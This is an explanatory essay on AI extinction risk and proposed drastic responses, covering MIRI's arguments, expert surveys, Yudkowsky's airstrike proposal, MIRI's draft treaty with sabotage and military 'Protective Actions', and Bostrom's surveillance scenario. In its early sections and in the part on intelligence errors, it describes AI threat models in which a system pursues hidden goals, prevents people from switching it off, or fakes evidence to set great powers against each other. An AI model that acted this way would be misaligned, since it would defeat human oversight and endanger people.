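# Fear of human extinction from AI and the case for drastic measures: the arguments, the public reaction and the dispute over speaking openly

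## What counts as a drastic measure, and who is in the dispute

Some AI researchers, and several heads of AI companies, think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Philosophers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The belief raises the question of what people may do to prevent this. Proposals range from petitions to a treaty that states would enforce by airstrike, and some critics argue that anyone who really held the belief would have to approve of private violence too. The main protest groups that hold the belief forbid violence outright.

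Much of the argument is about drastic measures, meaning actions that societies normally forbid or fear, such as military force, mass surveillance or sabotage. Defenders of these measures say the size of the danger justifies them.

### Why some researchers expect extinction

The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. No one has built it, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing number of companies that openly aim to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the subject for two decades, presents one of the most pessimistic versions of the case in *The Problem*.

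MIRI argues that AI progress will not stall at the human level, because transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add chips far more easily than evolution could enlarge the skull, and AI can help improve AI. It says a system able to complete long and difficult projects must pursue its goals persistently and work around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does without any feelings about chess. It also argues that developers cannot reliably choose those goals, because they write a learning procedure that produces a network whose inner workings they do not understand. Training rewards the behavior developers can see, but the system may pursue something else once it has other options. MIRI compares this to human evolution, which selected for having offspring but produced people who like junk food.

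A superintelligence with almost any unintended goal would come into conflict with people, because it would have a use for the energy and matter they depend on and a reason to keep them from switching it off or building a rival. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass at a construction site, which is cleared even though nobody hates it. Because the first serious failure could kill everyone, engineers could not rely on their usual method of breaking things and fixing them. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

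MIRI's argument depends heavily on its claim that most of the goals an AI system might end up with would be fatal to humans. But developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems to be helpful, and it is unclear how far that training shapes the systems' goals. MIRI argues that tests on weaker systems cannot settle this, because a system with no chance of seizing power faces different choices from one with a real chance. That is a fair point, though it also makes the theory hard to refute before a system is able to seize power.

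Other writers are alarmed or calm for different reasons. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not a system goes rogue, and that people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk. Amadori and colleagues also describe a broad camp that expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and military order, let alone causing human extinction.

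### How likely experts think it is

The warning reached a mass audience on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

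The signatories gave no probability. The usual source for one is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Depending on the question's wording, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 or 10 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of outcomes that bad at 10 percent or more.

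Estimates of the risk vary widely depending on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent. People who attend public events on the subject are mostly worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one at Harvard where the median audience member chose the range from 40 to 60 percent before anyone had spoken.

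Survey results also depend on the question asked. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when Karanam and a team at University College London asked some 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud.

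In September 2026 the topic was back in the headlines. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue what its developers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such figures rest on no data and make a wild claim look scientific. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, partly agrees. He told CNN in August that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess." Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected guesses from across the field. Yann LeCun, a leading skeptic, thinks extinction by AI is "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99 percent. All of these figures are opinions, and none is based on measurement.

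### From a probability to a decision

People can base a decision on even a guessed probability. They usually do this by calculating expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a farmer's $50,000 barn has a 1 percent chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, so insurance at $300 is a good buy even though the barn will probably be fine. If the barn were worth $5 million, the same 1 percent chance would justify paying up to $50,000.

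The same calculation used for the barn can be applied to the human population of roughly eight billion. A 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, about the death toll of the Second World War. A policy that lowered the chance by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives in expectation. Some philosophers also count the people who would otherwise have been born later. If there would have been a trillion of them, the same reduction would save another 100 million lives in expectation, and almost any ordinary drawback of the policy would look small by comparison.

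The expected-value calculation should use the change in the probability of extinction caused by a particular act. An estimate of 50 percent doesn't show whether blocking a road or bombing a data center would move the risk to 49 percent or to 51. By the same reckoning, an act that raises the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point adds 800,000 expected deaths, so high stakes magnify the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of success. Many people also reject expected value as a complete guide to conduct, because they hold that some acts are wrong whatever their expected value.

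### The parties

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, lasting at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely. It publishes arguments and policy proposals, while other groups organize street protests.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development by legal means. Its separate American counterpart, PauseAI US, makes volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law. Stop AI began in 2024 as a breakaway group. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had "kicked out" its two founders because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Stop AI accepts nonviolent lawbreaking but forbids violence, and its moderators told one newcomer that even talking about violence would get him banned from its forum. One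 founder reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute in 2025, and the group says it removed both founders that year.

Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of them have concluded that AI risk is among the best uses of both. Rationalists are an overlapping community, much of it online, who study how to reason well under uncertainty. Neither group is a formal organization, so neither has set rules on tactics. People in both often talk about expected value, which is one reason critics cite these groups when asking where such reasoning leads.

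Accelerationists want AI developed fast and oppose efforts to slow or stop it. Many people who don't use that label also want speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of researchers in which 29 percent favored developing AI as quickly as possible and four in ten did not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump also resists a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

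Other critics accept regulation but object to the talk of extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they argue that speculation about future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, lost privacy and the mistreatment of workers.

The AI companies are the oddest party to the dispute because their leaders warn of extinction but keep building AI. In a 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compares that post with his recent calls for calmer language. Some of the companies' staff find the position untenable. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," according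 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

### The measures

Two facts about a measure do most of the work in this dispute: who carries it out, and whether the law allows it.

| Measure | Who acts | Legal status | Where advocates stand |
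|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, open letters, policy proposals | Anyone | Legal | General support |
| Peaceful protest, hunger strikes | Individuals and groups | Legal in most democracies | PauseAI and Stop AI both protest |
| Civil disobedience | Individuals and groups | Illegal but nonviolent | Stop AI accepts it, PauseAI forbids it |
| Treaty backed by force | States | Lawful among states that sign; disputed against others | MIRI wants a global ban; advocates differ over force |
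| Global surveillance | States | Depends on the laws states pass | MIRI wants chips and computing sites tracked |
| Unilateral technical action | One company or one state | Mostly untested, probably illegal if it disables other people's systems | MIRI rejects a race to build superintelligence first |
| Private violence | Individuals or small groups | Illegal | PauseAI and Stop AI condemn it |

Advocates mostly lobby. The movement's founders "built think tanks, not mass movements," according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* (2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until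 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both requests are large, but neither group used drastic methods to make them.

Civil disobedience is a borderline case. Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and no one has alleged that it broke any law. In December 2025 the authorities booked him into a San Francisco jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. Violating such an order is illegal, but most of the harm falls on the protester, and few people on any side class it with sabotage.

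Treaties operate on a larger scale because states can use lawful force, meaning coercion under published rules that people can predict and avoid. MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch," meaning the ability to find the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and shut it down on command. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of such a treaty. Neither proposal, as written, requires bombing, but a ban needs some way to deal with a country that ignores it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, proposed one in TIME magazine in 2023, writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

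Surveillance arises from the same problem. The monitoring MIRI describes covers chips and computing sites. If dangerous AI ever needed only ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to watch ordinary people. Advocates' support for the milder version is little evidence that they would support this.

Unilateral action requires no agreement. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that whoever first builds superintelligence could use it to stop all other AI programs by threat or attack. Researchers call a single act that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI a "pivotal act". The plan depends on the builder being able to control the system, which MIRI denies. MIRI believes superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it, so having the "right" people race to build it would not help.

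The protest groups most firmly reject private violence, meaning illegal violence by people acting without state authority. After a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Stop AI restated its commitment to nonviolence within days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit and PauseAI's largest single funder, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

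## The case for a treaty enforced by military force

In late March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He had one day to write his reply, which appeared in TIME on March 29. People on every side still cite the reply, often inaccurately, when they argue about AI and military force.

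### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

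The article became notorious for its proposals on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

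Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attack. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept developing it. He replied within two days that he meant the allies would bomb the data center with conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, but still held that the allies should strike even if the data center's owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

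He had been less careful on a podcast before the article, when he imagined a future in which the United States and China had signed a treaty to enforce a ban with nuclear weapons. He later said he had been speaking off the cuff, and wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing."

The original article also described no steps between the intelligence report and the airstrike. Yudkowsky describes some in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he reserves a conventional missile for "the last extremity of failed diplomacy." He imagines that North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says the United States and China should first explain that they are terrified and will destroy the site unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a strike with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the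 exchange, but he would accept the risk.

Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He wrote in 2023 that he expected everyone to die, and that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives. He included the threat against countries outside the treaty because a plan that needed every country's consent would give any one of them a veto.

### Lawful force and other violence

Critics asked how someone who calls for airstrikes can claim to oppose violence. Yudkowsky grants the libertarian point that every tax rests on a threat, because a person who refuses to pay the tax and then the fine, and then tries to escape from jail, will eventually face a gun. He also admits that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war.

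Yudkowsky answers that people can live with force when it is "predictable and avoidable." In a well-run country, force comes from a short list of sources, such as the city and the national government, and even someone who isn't clever can learn their rules. People who pay their taxes know they won't be shot over them. A man with a firebomb isn't on that list, and nobody can learn his rules. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face only the predictable kind of force. Altman would know that the law forbids building superintelligence, and could avoid that force by not building it.

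The distinction explains why most people feel safer near someone lobbying for a harsh law than near someone planning an attack, and why it is misleading to call both of them violent. But a law can be unjust even if people can predict and avoid the violence that enforces it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who can avoid violence by handing two thirds of his harvest to his lord.

The distinction fits some states badly. One Russian reader of the essay replied that his country writes laws so that everyone breaks them, which leaves officials free to punish whomever they like. Nobody can avoid that kind of state force. The distinction also fits an airstrike less well than a tax. A government that orders an illegal data center can avoid the strike by closing the site, but a technician working there or a family living next door may not know that anyone has issued a warning.

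Yudkowsky thinks advocates should state the threat plainly anyway. One reason is honesty. He believes people who propose a law should admit what harm enforcing it could do, so that opponents can argue that the harm is too great. He also expected critics to call him naive if he left enforcement out. But his main reason is deterrence, which works only on people who know about the threat. He thinks Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler took polite British warnings as a sign of weakness, and he blames a similar misunderstanding for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

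The German case is less clear-cut than he suggests. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, had assured Hitler that Britain was bluffing, and blunter wording might not have convinced Hitler otherwise. A threat has to be credible as well as clear, so states would have to show that they meant it, for instance by shutting down their own large training runs first.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would allow

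In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a full legal text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. Abecassis, one of the four, describes it as a defensive military coalition like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

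The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Members could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve and watch any run above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit. Existing models could stay in use.

The draft relies mainly on monitoring hardware to check compliance. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs, so inspectors could track the supply by watching a few factories. Members would have to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

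The draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years (10,000 ÷ 3⁵), and inspectors could no longer find it by looking for large buildings.

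The mildest enforcement steps come first. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also request a short-notice inspection. If the Executive Council approves, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The council, which at first includes only the United States and China, can respond to a violation by ordering closer monitoring, making the offender give up hardware or calling for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

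Article XII defines these actions, which include hacking to sabotage an AI project, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware. A member may take them against any country or group, inside or outside the treaty, given "credible evidence" that the target is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would lead it to end the action. It may not use the action as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory.

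A member could strike without permission, and the council would review the attack only afterward, to decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. MIRI says the council acts by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The duty to spare civilians is also limited, because it applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements."

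Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate for it. This may be the most useful military clause in the draft. If the United States bombed a data center in a third country, China would have agreed not to retaliate. The country under attack would be bound by the same promise only if it had joined the treaty.

Most arms control treaties leave such threats unstated, but MIRI's drafters put theirs in writing because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because written rules can also limit abuse. They cite three precedents: Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010; the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025; and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

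The treaty's advocates concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin with smaller steps, such as promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and telling each other about major training runs in advance.

### A similar threat with a calmer reception

Others besides advocates of a ban have contemplated attacks on data centers. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would act to stop a rival from building AI capable of dominating it. The threatened power would spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack it openly through computer networks, and might finally bomb the data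 centers. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and said the leading AI powers were already in it.

The strategy has a different purpose from MIRI's treaty. MIRI wants to stop superintelligence everywhere, including in the countries that do the enforcing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any one state from racing to dominance, and they expect AI development and economic competition to continue. Their strategy needs no treaty, because each state would threaten its rivals out of self-interest. But if all the major powers moved toward superintelligence at about the same speed, perhaps none would feel threatened enough to attack, and they could all build it, which would worry MIRI.

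Policy specialists received the paper more calmly than the TIME article. One reader who had worked in Washington praised it for including conventional strikes and was puzzled that anyone in AI policy considered it a gaffe to mention them. This reader said the gaffe in Washington would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out force. Another participant in the discussion recalled colleagues describing Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes as one of the worst things anyone had done for AI policy.

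The prominence of Schmidt and Wang probably explains some of the difference. The paper also set out an escalation ladder, a concept familiar to military planners, while Yudkowsky had gone straight to the most extreme step. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly predicted what frightened states would do, whereas Yudkowsky told states what they ought to do, in a magazine for the general public, and used the words "nuclear exchange" alongside his recommendation. Still, the two proposals carry much the same danger for anyone living near a data center.

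### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that military enforcement cuts the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either. On these assumptions, enforcement averts 400 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8 billion) and adds 20 million (0.01 × 2 billion), which makes it look well worth the risk.

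If enforcement cuts the risk of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, the result reverses, because it averts 8 million expected deaths but still adds 20 million. Enforcement breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points (20 million ÷ 8 billion), though this threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths added by war | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
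|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 0.25 points |
| The chance of war rises by 5 points | 100 million | 1.25 points |
| The war kills 5 billion people | 50 million | 0.625 points |
| Extinction also costs a trillion future lives | 20 million | 0.002 points |

The last row holds only if humanity always recovers from a nuclear war. If one in a hundred such wars led to permanent collapse, the break-even point would rise about sixfold, to 0.012 points.

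Enforcement also cannot remove more risk than exists. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent, so on the original assumptions enforcement would break even by removing only about 0.3 percent of that risk. At the 5 percent that Grace and colleagues found in one version of their survey, it would have to remove a twentieth of the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it would have to remove about two thirds, which would be hard for any treaty. People who agree on how terrible nuclear war would be can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the airstrikes.

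The case for military force should count only the reduction in risk that force adds to what sanctions and export controls can achieve, a point some effective altruists made against the TIME article. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research and to cut an offender off from chips and the internet. The remaining danger might then be much smaller than it is today, and the case for bombing weaker.

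MIRI would reply that sanctions work slowly, while AI may advance quickly. Its draft treaty lets existing chips keep running, and the drafters acknowledge that a country that broke the rules might therefore need little time to build something dangerous. If members destroyed the chips and the factories, they write, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The treaty relies on the threat of force partly because its limits on hardware are lenient.

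### Nuclear brinkmanship

Critics of the TIME article argued that an ultimatum would raise the risk of war and do nothing about AI. They asked readers to imagine China telling the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more demands. It would probably hide its data centers and speed up its research. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war with a nuclear power.

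Yudkowsky's proposal differs from this in ways that favor it. The threat would come from a coalition of great powers that had accepted the same ban, so a country that complied would give up only what they had already given up, and it would have less reason to fear later demands on other matters. The coalition would also announce the rule years ahead, before any country had built the data center and staked its national pride on it.

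These replies are most convincing when the violator is a small, isolated country, and much less so when it is the United States or China. Enforcement would then mean war between the two states that run the treaty, and the risk of nuclear war would rise by far more than 1 percentage point. Using Russia as an example, Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that if the allies really believed a Russian GPU farm could kill everyone, they would attack it whatever Russia threatened, so it would be safer if Russia knew this in advance.

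History gives some reason to doubt him. The strikes that MIRI and Yudkowsky cite as precedents all hit countries without nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, largely because a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. States have tolerated a great deal from opponents who can retaliate. Yudkowsky would say that nobody in those cases expected to die if they held off. That is true, but leaders would have to share his certainty before it changed their behavior.

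### Force against states that never signed

International agreements normally bind only the countries that join them. Yudkowsky accepted this point in 2023 and called his threat against countries outside the treaty "extraordinary." He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Without the strike, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

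The attack on Osirak shows that a country can bomb a dangerous facility abroad without setting off a wider war, but it is poor evidence that the law permits such attacks. No treaty authorized the bombing, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. Some historians also think it drove Iraq to start a larger and more secret weapons program.

In Article XII, MIRI appeals to self-defense, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and arguing that the threat may develop so fast that states have to act before superintelligence exists. But Article 51 refers to self-defense against an armed attack, and lawyers who accept striking first usually require that an attack be imminent. A country that trains a large model to design medicines is not about to attack anyone deliberately. The treaty's members can agree not to object to each other's strikes, but they cannot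 waive the rights of a country that has not joined.

The Security Council could solve the legal problem by authorizing force. If the United States and China both supported the treaty, they would still have to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to use their vetoes. Without the Council's authorization, a strike could be illegal even if it were predictable and avoidable in Yudkowsky's sense.

Critics also make this objection on moral grounds. In their example, Uganda builds an AI system to find a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. Outsiders order it to stop, under a treaty it never accepted, and bomb it if it refuses. MIRI's draft partly answers this by permitting AI built for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and MIRI suggests rewarding countries that join with access to computing facilities. Uganda could probably get its cure another way, but it would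 still have no say in the rule, which two much richer countries would write and could amend.

### Bad intelligence

The treaty's members would rely on their intelligence agencies to decide when to bomb. Satellites can spot a large building and its power supply, but they can't see what the chips inside are computing, and chips that run an existing model for ordinary customers can also train a forbidden one. MIRI's drafters think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell which they were doing. A country outside the treaty would have no duty to let inspectors in.

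Even a good detection system raises many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 large data centers outside the treaty are secretly training dangerous models. If analysts catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the 990 harmless sites, they will report about 59 data centers, of which only 9, or about 15 percent, are guilty.

One troubling precedent the draft cites is the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which the United States and Britain carried out to damage the country's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Critics also worry that an AI system already trying to harm people could fake evidence of a secret cluster so that the great powers fight over it.

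The draft contains protections against such errors. It draws on information from several countries' agencies and offers asylum to whistleblowers. Inspections could clear many of the 50 innocent sites in the example, at least in countries that allow them. The public statement that must accompany a strike would let others check the claim, but only after the building had been destroyed. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal is cruder but in one respect less prone to error. It treats any large unmonitored cluster as a violation, whatever the chips are doing, and agencies are better at finding buildings than at judging intentions. Under this simpler rule, however, states would sometimes knowingly bomb a site that had done no harm.

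Requiring more proof would reduce these mistakes but increase the chance of acting too late. MIRI's drafters accept a low standard of proof because they think waiting too long could kill everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would set a much higher standard.

### The fear of world tyranny

Opponents also argue that nobody could enforce a permanent ban without a global dictatorship. Yudkowsky replies that in the 1940s and 1950s, some people believed that only a world tyranny could stop every country from building nuclear weapons. Governments instead created a system of treaties and inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it while detesting each other. Ordinary people never had to take orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He adds that a law against spending billions of dollars on an illegal data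 center would be a very small new restriction for almost everyone.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a dictatorship could work. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The nuclear precedent is weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would succeed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has survived those failures because a country can own a nuclear bomb without using it. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, a ban would have to work far better than the nuclear system has.

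AI is also harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, because many businesses want AI chips while hardly anyone needs enriched uranium. Under the draft treaty, members would punish people for forbidden research, and could interview scientists and track where they worked. The drafters estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. That is far fewer people than a police state watches, but many more than work on nuclear weapons in most countries.

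MIRI's drafters admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence and rule unchallenged. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting new police powers now to prevent a dictatorship that may never come.

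The policing would also have to extend to home computers if training ever took so little computing power that it could run on them. MIRI's drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they write that it would be wrong to try.

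## Global surveillance and unilateral action by AI developers

MIRI's draft treaty would leave home computers alone, so it doesn't address a technology that could kill billions and that anyone could use at home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered that case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and described a system that would watch everyone on Earth. Other writers have imagined bypassing governments through a "pivotal act", in which the first company with a powerful and obedient AI uses it to disable everyone else's AI.

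### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is an altered history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion using glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students barred from the field would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the same method. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

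The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

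His threshold for devastation, well short of extinction, is the death of 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

A world can be vulnerable in other ways besides easily made bombs. Powerful states might have strong reasons to do something catastrophic, for instance if launching nuclear missiles first would let them escape retaliation. Millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases, or scientists might destroy the world by accident. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same category as the nuclear first strike, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. Surveillance of private citizens would do little about such a race. He thinks it calls for global governance, meaning an authority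 that can make states keep to an agreement.

### The surveillance scenario

Bostrom first considers milder remedies. He rejects halting all invention as unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this fails if attack stays easier than defense. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Halving that number would hardly matter if a single attacker could destroy civilization, but it might save everyone if destroying it took several thousand attackers. Since nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, he guesses that halving the residual would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

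That leaves preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates it with a system he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the wearer's hand movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

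Every country would have to take part in the surveillance, because one gap could be fatal. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Some authority would have to compel such a state to participate. He writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice.

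He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning before building the surveillance system. A blogger might explain how to misuse a published result, and states would then have days or hours to react, while the system would take years to build. One option is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused.

### How far Bostrom endorses it

Bostrom's paper argues for mass surveillance less strongly than critics often claim. He calls it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He argues that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favor more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against. His practical suggestions are modest, such as background checks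 for staff in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment.

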